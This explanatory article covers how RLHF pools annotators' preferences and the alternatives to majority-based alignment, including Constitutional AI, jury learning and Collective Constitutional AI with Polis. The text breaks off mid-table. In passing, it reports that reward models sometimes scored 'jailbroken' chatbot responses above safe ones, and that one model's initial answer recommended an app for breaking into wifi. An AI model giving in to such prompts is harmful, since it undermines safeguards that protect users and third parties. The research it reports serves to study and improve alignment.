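# Collective Constitutional AI, jury learning and democratic policy development as alternatives to majority-based alignment

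## How people's judgements become a model's values

Collective Constitutional AI, jury learning and democratic policy development are three methods for deciding whose views an artificial intelligence system should follow when people disagree. Researchers proposed them between 2022 and 2024 as alternatives to majoritarian alignment, the usual practice, in which a developer pools many people's judgements into one target and trains a model to match it. The largest group's views tend to prevail in the pooled target, and smaller groups' views can be left out. "Alignment" here means getting a system to behave as people intend or would approve of. The systems are mostly language models, which generate text, and classifiers, which sort text into categories such as toxic and not toxic.

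### Learning from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text, which alone does not make it a useful assistant. In an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a large model at this stage was given an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. The developer first trains the model to follow instructions, then collects people's preferences between its responses and fits a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. The reward model's scores then guide further training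 of the main model.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early, well-documented example of the procedure. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who label or rank the examples a model learns from. The annotators wrote sample answers, which the researchers used to begin training the model to follow instructions. The annotators then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each pair of responses in a ranking became one record, made up of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, so a ranking of four responses produced six records and a ranking of nine produced 36.

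Such a record contains very little information. Some developers ask annotators to rate how strongly they prefer one response, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The choice is also subjective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture. An annotator may favour a response because it is long, or because it sounds confident even when it is wrong, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

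To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_j} + e^{r_i}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are two responses to the same prompt, $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their scores. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

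Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. For each pair, the training procedure assigns a penalty, or loss, of $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the procedure adjusts the reward model to make such cases rarer. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen.

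The main model then writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Leaving aside a further term that they used to protect the model's general abilities, the quantity to maximise was, on average over prompts and responses:

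$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that response, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. No person judges anything at this stage, so the annotators' comparisons affect it only through $r$.

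The method worked well enough to change the industry. Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so most of the data doesn't show whether a second person would have disagreed.

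RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where it matters much less who does the grading. For other tasks, according to Lambert, they use a mixture of judgements from professional annotators and from other AI models, in proportions that the leading companies do not disclose.

### Constitutional AI

The large-scale use of AI judgements goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model checks responses against it during training.

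Training has two stages. In the first, researchers give a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answers, they instruct it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and then to rewrite the answer in response to that criticism. In the wifi example, the original answer recommended an app, and the rewritten one advised against the break-in as an invasion of privacy. The researchers repeated this cycle four times per prompt and trained a model on the revisions.

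In the second stage, this newly trained model produces two responses to each prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them in place of a human annotator, using a principle again drawn at random. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and describes the preferred response as the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two responses become the label for that pair. As in the usual procedure, a reward model is then fitted to the labels, and the main model is trained on its scores. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and generated 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness with this method. For helpfulness they used 135,296 comparisons by human annotators, so the original method replaced only part of the human feedback.

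One attraction of the method is that outsiders can read and debate the 16 sentences that set out the developer's aims. They could learn little about those aims from tens of thousands of labels, even published ones. But someone has to choose the sentences. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and suggested that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that a constitution moves the pooling of opinions up a level without removing it, because people must still decide which principles to include and which one gives way when two conflict.

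In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic says the new document replaces the earlier list of standalone principles with long explanations of the reasons behind the desired behaviour. Claude models use the constitution to generate training data and to rank possible responses, so its wording still matters a good deal to how the finished model behaves.

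### Three things called majoritarian

The word "majoritarian" covers three different mechanisms in this literature, and a remedy for one of them need not touch the others.

The simplest way to combine annotators' judgements is a majority vote. Suppose three of five annotators call an online comment toxic and two do not. The usual procedure stores only the comment and the majority label, "toxic". The dataset doesn't record the count or who dissented, so the entry would be identical if all five had found the comment toxic.

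Splits of this kind are common. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. When any rating of 1 or more counted as "toxic", annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. The ratings came from a survey of 17,280 people in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had personally experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. In another three-to-two split, the two outvoted annotators might therefore be the only ones who had ever been targeted by such a comment.

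Instead of taking a majority vote, a developer can keep disaggregated labels, meaning all five judgements and the identity of each annotator. Training can still favour the majority because of the loss function. An output of "toxic" contradicts two annotators and "not toxic" contradicts three, so a classifier that must give one answer per comment has the lowest loss when it outputs "toxic". Gordon and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of majority-voice results, one that operates even when the labels haven't been merged. A classifier that outputs a probability does a little better, since its best answer for this comment is 60%. That figure preserves the size of the minority but not who is in it or why they object, and a moderation system that removes everything above 50% will still remove the comment.

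The remaining mechanism is the single score that a reward model gives each response. If the same five people compare two chatbot responses, A and B, and three prefer A, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit those choices put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all five people were torn and each would pick A 60% of the time. The formula doesn't include who made each judgement, so settled disagreement between people has the same effect on the scores as indecision within each person. Halpern and colleagues say this approach assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a shared truth.

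Later training can widen the gap. Suppose that judgements split three to two in favour of A, the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. The best possible policy under the objective above would then give A in about 98% of the cases where it gives either A or B.

Averaging people's judgements differs from taking a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average success against all the alternatives, so a compromise can beat the favourite of a narrow majority. They also report that many prominent developers combine two of the mechanisms by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The term "majoritarian" therefore fits the pooled score only loosely, but is a fair description of the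 voted label.

### Two democratic traditions

Political thinkers debated how groups should make decisions long before reward models existed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) divides current approaches to public input into two schools.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Its practitioners take the preferences as given and compare the rules. For the five annotators, they would ask why three votes should be enough, whether some annotators' votes should count for more, and what each possible rule would do across thousands of comments. RLHF already falls within social choice, and Huang and colleagues list the Bradley–Terry model among the ideas the two share.

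Deliberative theory arose in reaction to such mechanical methods. Its supporters believe people should exchange reasons before they decide, as they do in citizens' assemblies, where members of the public meet to discuss an issue. On this view, the five people who judged the toxic comment should have talked before they voted. One of them may have recognised a slur that the others missed, and a conversation might have changed the split to four to one, or left it at three to two with everybody clearer about the reason. Deliberation does not guarantee agreement, so a group may still need a voting rule afterwards. Some online tools combine the two traditions by letting people write statements for one another to vote on.

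The three alternatives to majoritarian alignment draw on these traditions and intervene at different points in training:

- Collective Constitutional AI changes the text a model learns from: Huang and colleagues built a constitution out of statements that members of the American public had written and voted on, and left the rest of the training procedure alone.
- Democratic policy development changes the process that writes the text: Konya, Schirch and Irwin (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, had the public discuss how AI assistants should behave, turned the points of consensus into draft guidelines, and refined the drafts with experts and the public before a final vote.
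- Jury learning changes the people whose labels count: Gordon and colleagues require the developer to say which kinds of annotator, and in what proportion, decide a classifier's output.

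## The case for one pooled preference, and the theory against it

### What pooling does well

Pooling works best on questions that have a right answer. If annotators compare two responses about a drug dosage and one of the responses is wrong, their disagreement is error, and combining their votes removes some of it. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet made the point precise in 1785, in what is now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and that each person independently has the same probability $p$ of choosing it. The majority is then correct with probability

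$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. Five people who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 68% of the time, and 101 such people do so about 98% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the theorem's conditions: two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and independent. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. Independence can also fail, because annotators who follow the same written instructions may all make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann write in the same entry that the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results is that an objectively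 correct option exists. A dosage question has one, but the question of whether a chatbot should joke about religion may not, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

Equality is a separate argument for pooling, and it does not need a right answer. A reward model gives every comparison the same weight, whoever made it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the matching standard for elections, anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same. For a choice between two options there is even a theorem, due to Kenneth May, which List, in *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, counts with Condorcet's as one of the two best-known supports for majority rule. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike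 and responds in the right direction when somebody changes their vote. Anyone who wants to give a minority extra weight must therefore give up the equal treatment of voters, and must also decide which minority deserves the weight. (In annotation the equality holds between judgements. A person who labels ten times as many comparisons has ten times the influence.)

Pooling is also cheap, because the developer can buy one judgement per comparison, train one reward model and avoid recording the annotators' backgrounds. It produces a single default model, which the developer can test before release and outsiders can criticise, knowing that other users get the same one. Conitzer and colleagues are sympathetic to building several systems for groups that disagree, but they warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and may come into conflict if their goals differ. They add that an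 institution such as the US federal government may need one system for everybody.

These are good reasons, and they are probably decisive for much of what people ask a chatbot. They are weaker when annotators want different things, and in those cases it matters what the pooled score computes.

### Three responses and two winners

Suppose annotators compare three responses to the same prompt. Sixty per cent rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it wins every majority contest. B loses to A but beats C unanimously. The average win rate against the other two responses is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

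A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs puts B first. With C's score set at zero, A scores about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The scores imply the wrong split for every pair:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first response | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The averages, however, are exactly right. A's two implied shares average 60%, and B's (58% against A, 82% against C) average 70%. This follows from how the fitting works. The loss reaches its minimum only when no change to any single score would reduce it further, and at that point every response $i$ satisfies

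$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of annotators who prefer $i$ to $j$. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so ranking responses by score and ranking them by average win rate produce the same order.

That is why Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda championed in the eighteenth century. In its usual form, each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. The hundred annotators in the example would give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Condorcet instead advocated pairwise majority voting, which would pick A.

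So the pooled score can favour B even when a majority prefers A. B wins because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of annotators put A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Defenders of pooling can fairly call that a virtue, since the usual complaint is that majorities get everything. Critics reply that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

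Its dependence on the other responses is more troubling. If the developer removes C, A leads B by about 0.41, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Changing C's share of the pool can also reverse the order. If the developer draws both members of each pair at random from a pool in which A and B are equally common, A leads when C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B leads when C makes up more. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so C's share may reflect only how the model sampled its responses. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is unstable when someone adds near-duplicates. They also report a repair that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires someone to define when two responses count as close.

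The result also reverses, and A comes first again, if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, as many do. Halpern and colleagues show that this step turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

Finally, annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards such tactics. Some rules resist them better in particular settings. For example, if three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of ten, the low rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting a zero, but the median stays at 6.

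### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, a lapse of attention and the criterion the annotator was applying.

They give each response $a$ a utility $u(a,z)$, which measures how good the response is in the hidden context $z$. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. They prove that the fitted scores then rank responses by their Borda count, pooled over all hidden contexts. They then ask when this ranking matches the ranking by average utility, $\bar u(a)=\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$.

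Under mild conditions, the two orders agree if hidden context adds random noise to each response's utility, independently and with the same distribution for every response. This result supports pooling when disagreement has no pattern, but it fails when one group has a consistent stake in one kind of response.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units, including it raises average utility by 3.2 units. But 80% of comparisons go against including it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank options correctly by average utility from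 such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that intense preferences should always win.

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. A wide range suggests that something not recorded in the data is influencing the judgements.

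To test the idea, they used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The combined data did not show which criterion applied to each pair, so the criterion was a hidden context. They then checked whether reward models scored safe responses higher than "jailbroken" ones, in which a chatbot had given in to a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the jailbroken response higher for 25.1% of the prompts. One trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. For the version with a fixed set of scores, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers used its average score and 13.4% when they used a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of each response's range. With the pessimistic estimate, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%,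 compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

The experiment shows that the method can detect a conflict that nobody labelled. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a difference in values among people following the same instructions. Pessimistic scoring is also a value judgement, because it comes close to giving a veto to whoever objects most. That is attractive for dangerous requests, but less so for a joke that a few people dislike.

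### A unanimous preference reversed

The results so far let the reward model give each response its own score. Real reward models must score responses that nobody has judged, so they compute every score from shared parameters, and this causes a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which fixed numerical features describe each response and the score is a weighted sum of those features. They ask whether fitting the weights respects two axioms, meaning requirements that a reasonable rule should satisfy:

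- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it must rank higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, the result must be that ranking.

The Bradley–Terry loss fails both tests, as does a broad family of similar loss functions. The second failure is no surprise, since B beat A in the earlier example. It is also an odd objection to majoritarian alignment, because the problem is that the pooled score doesn't follow the majority closely enough. Failing Pareto optimality is harder to excuse, because every standard voting rule satisfies it, and so does Bradley–Terry when each response's score can be set independently.

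The proof uses two abstract features, which for illustration could be bluntness and warmth. Three responses differ greatly: *a* has bluntness 2 and warmth 1, *b* has 1 and 1, and *c* has 0 and 0. Each also has a near-copy. The near-copy of *c* is very slightly less blunt and, by an even smaller amount, warmer. In this example, 60% of annotators like bluntness but care far more about warmth, while the other 40% dislike bluntness. The first group prefers the near-copy to *c* because it is warmer, and the second because it is less blunt. But the fitted weights depend mostly on the large differences between *a*, *b* and *c*, which are best explained by a weight of about 0.27 for bluntness and almost zero for warmth. The near-copy therefore scores slightly lower than *c*, even though every annotator prefers it.

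Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. They prove that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it does. Many reward models also adjust their features during training instead of holding them fixed, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer models. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response that wins the most majority contests among those the model can place there, and never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model does. Both remedies are designed to agree with majorities, so neither would help the students who need to know about Pell Grants.

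### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

If a developer can't use comparisons to identify the response with the highest average utility, it might still settle for one that comes close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how close a method is guaranteed to come. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, while one with a distortion of 3 may deliver only a third of it.

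They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, so each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. The number $\eta$ measures how reliably choices reflect utilities. At $\eta=5$, somebody who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first more than 99% of the time.

An example shows how pooled votes can hide a difference in welfare. Suppose $\eta$ is still 5, and one fifth of annotators value a particular response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining four fifths value that response at 0 and every other at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses its favourite, while the majority's preference is so weak that it votes against that response only about 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits almost exactly 50–50. The totals would give a developer no reason to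 prefer any response, yet the minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues build on this kind of case to prove that, if each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\eta=5$. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of that figure, about 6.4. Once training has to keep the model close to its starting point, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with $\eta$. That last proof relies on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model tends to write. The paper leaves open what happens when the two match.

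Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare. It uses no scores and seeks a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the A/B/C example, however, A beats both B and C, so Nash learning without a drift penalty would produce A every time, even though 40% of annotators rank it last. Because the guarantee concerns average welfare, a method can meet it and still give a minority nothing in a particular case.

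### From a small lead to near-certainty

Training the main model on the scores can magnify a lead, as it did with the three-to-two split that became 98%. Under the training objective given earlier, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the model's starting probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the growth steeper. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a prompt for which 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% the other, a score gap of only 0.04. If the starting model gives both responses equally often, a $\beta$ of 1 preserves the 51–49 split, a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes it about 60–40 and a $\beta$ of 0.01 makes it about 98–2. With no drift penalty, the model gives the majority's choice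 every time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme outcome, in which the minority's preference almost disappears, preference collapse.

With equal starting probabilities and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula gives B about 95% of the time for the scores in the A/B/C example. A, the favourite of 60% of annotators, appears in less than 5% of responses.

A strong drift penalty does not solve the problem, because it preserves the starting model's biases. If the starting model strongly favours one of two responses, the trained model may still favour it whatever the annotators said, even when the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues experimented on two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and found that the starting model usually gave nearly all of the probability to one of two sampled responses. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a longer response's probability is the product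 of more token probabilities and so tends to be much lower.

They replaced the drift penalty with a term that encourages variety and makes the best policy reproduce the reward model's odds, so a 51–49 preference stays 51–49. The basic version made OPT-1.3B produce nearly meaningless text, so they applied the new term only to responses that the starting model considered reasonably likely. The revised method reduced a measure of the mismatch between the main model and the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. But matching the reward model also reproduces its errors. On the scores in the table above, a perfectly matched model would favour B over A by 58 to 42, although annotators favour A by 60 to 40.

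Collapse to a single answer is sometimes desirable. Somebody who asks about a drug dosage should get the best-supported answer every time, and a chatbot shouldn't help with a poisoning in 2% of cases because 2% of annotators approved. But the same training step also pushes the model toward one answer on questions of taste and value, where a 51–49 split reflects real differences between people rather than uncertainty about a correct answer.

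### Choosing a rule, within Arrow's limits

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should face these problems openly. Every developer who trains on several people's judgements already uses a rule for combining them, usually without having chosen it. Social choice theory offers many rules with known properties, and Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use the theory when deciding whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. They expect this to bring a fairer system, wider public acceptance and fewer mistakes, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

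One of its proposals changes RLHF very little. Several annotators rank the same responses, the developer combines their rankings with a stated voting rule, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, a model predicts how people with particular characteristics would rate a response. The developer then applies a stated rule to the ratings predicted for people in a representative sample of everyone affected. In both cases, critics could dispute the rule instead of having to infer it from the model's behaviour.

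Any rule they adopt will be open to dispute. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. His requirements, as summarised by Conitzer and colleagues, look modest. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings and produce a complete and consistent order. If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking must place A above B. The collective order of A and B must also depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these requirements.

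The Borda count violates independence, which is why removing C changed the winner. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but can fail to produce an order. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. From these votes, the Borda count chooses C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, chooses B.

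Arrow's theorem therefore applies equally to pooled scores and to any alternative that turns several people's rankings into one, so it does not count against pooled scores in particular. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual way out is to relax independence. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's version of that condition was too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Maskin's weaker version lets the collective order of two options also depend on what people rank between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this version together with several other conditions that nearly all familiar voting rules meet. Maskin's proof assumed an infinitely large electorate, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result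 to finite groups.

This is probably the best theoretical defence of what reward models do. In the A/B/C example, the minority ranks A below C, while the majority ranks B directly below A. This is some evidence that the minority minds A more than the majority minds B, which favours choosing B. The argument is persuasive when C is a serious alternative that people have thought about, but much less so when C is one of a dozen paraphrases a model happened to generate.

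## Collective Constitutional AI: principles accepted across opinion groups

In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public propose principles and vote on them. A principle enters the constitution only if every opinion group among the voters supports it strongly enough. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried the method in 2023. They described the experiment in a blog post that October and in a longer paper in 2024.

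### Why ask the public

Huang and colleagues argue that developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves. Models tend to express the values of a narrow part of society, and whether their output is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Whether a remark is demeaning, for example, depends on who hears it and in what setting. The people most exposed to a harm are often well placed to recognise it, and even a careful team inside a company will probably miss some harms if it is small.

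They also borrow an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that alignment requires principles that people widely consider fair, not the discovery of the true moral theory. One way to find such principles is to use a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People can accept the result while disagreeing with parts of it.

A written constitution makes public involvement practical, because proposing a rule takes no technical skill. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the technique is more open to democratic oversight than traditional training methods. In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues add that public input can expose blind spots in a developer's design, and that a single community could use the same process to get a model suited to its needs.

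### A sample of Americans

The researchers considered recruiting participants through social media advertisements, their own contacts and affinity groups such as Black in AI, but settled on a sample of 1,002 US adults chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company that recruited the participants had no means of tracking it.

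Participants also had to know something about AI. Two screening questions asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and which news articles they had read in the past four months. The researchers invited only people who picked generative AI in both answers, because pilots without the filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since a survey had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can know of ChatGPT without having recently talked and read about it, so the filter probably excluded well over 42% of adults. Many of those excluded will still use AI systems or be subject to their decisions.

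### Statements, votes and moderators

The exercise ran on Polis, an open-source website where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. It opened with 21 seed statements that the researchers had written as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, a rule that reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which doesn't match its own totals.)

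The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements using criteria fixed in advance and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or technically impossible. It rewrote some statements so that it could keep them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about how an AI should treat users. But it cut "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model could not report anything. In the blog post, Huang and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. Moderation removed about three quarters of the submissions, a larger cut than the voting later made, though many of those submissions repeated ideas found in the statements that were kept.

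The seed statements may also have influenced the outcome more than the researchers supposed. They thought this unlikely because only the first few voters would have been likely to see the seeds among so many other statements. But in *Polis*, a description of the website by its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report that early statements reach more voters than late ones and collect a disproportionate share of the votes. At least nine of the 21 seeds reached the finished constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements. The researchers therefore supplied part of the public's constitution themselves, though those seeds may well have been included on their merits, since few people want a chatbot to endorse torture.

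### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis groups people by how they vote, without using their demographic traits or the wording of the statements. It puts the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, entering 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". It replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.

Polis then applies principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most, and uses the top two to place every participant on a flat map. People who voted alike appear close together. The k-means algorithm divides the map into $k$ groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average position of its members. Polis tries every $k$ from two to five and keeps the division whose groups are most compact and best separated. It found two groups in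 the 2023 data.

An earlier case from Taiwan shows why such a map is useful. In 2015, close to 2,000 people took part in a Polis consultation on whether and how Uber should operate there. Small and colleagues report that participants divided into a group in favour of Uber and a group against it, and that this division accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, compared with 6.2% for the next most important direction. Yet statements about passenger safety, fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers had broad support in both groups. A simple poll on Uber could easily have missed this agreement.

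The map of American opinion about AI is based on thinner data. Each participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, or roughly one in seven, so averages stood in for the missing votes in most of the table. To compensate, Polis moves people who cast few votes outwards from the centre of the map, an adjustment that Small and colleagues themselves call "somewhat ad hoc". A deep division would still show up despite these approximations, but people near the boundary could easily have ended up in either group.

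### The group-aware consensus score

To choose statements for the constitution, the researchers ranked them by group-aware consensus (GAC), a score that multiplies together each opinion group's rate of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s), \qquad P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)=\frac{1+A_{g,s}}{2+N_{g,s}}$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $G$ is the set of opinion groups, $N_{g,s}$ is the number of votes that members of group $g$ cast on $s$, and $A_{g,s}$ is the number of those votes that were "agree". The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward one half when a group has cast few votes, and with no votes it is exactly one half. If four people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all of them agree, each group's estimate is 5/6 and the GAC is 0.69. With five people in each group, the GAC is 0.73. A "pass" counts in $N_{g,s}$ but not in $A_{g,s}$, so it lowers the score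 as much as a "disagree" does.

The experiment's cut-off was 0.723. The following table applies it to hypothetical statements in a population split into two opinion groups, one with 70% of participants and the other with 30%. There are enough votes that the cautious terms make no difference.

| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall agreement | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
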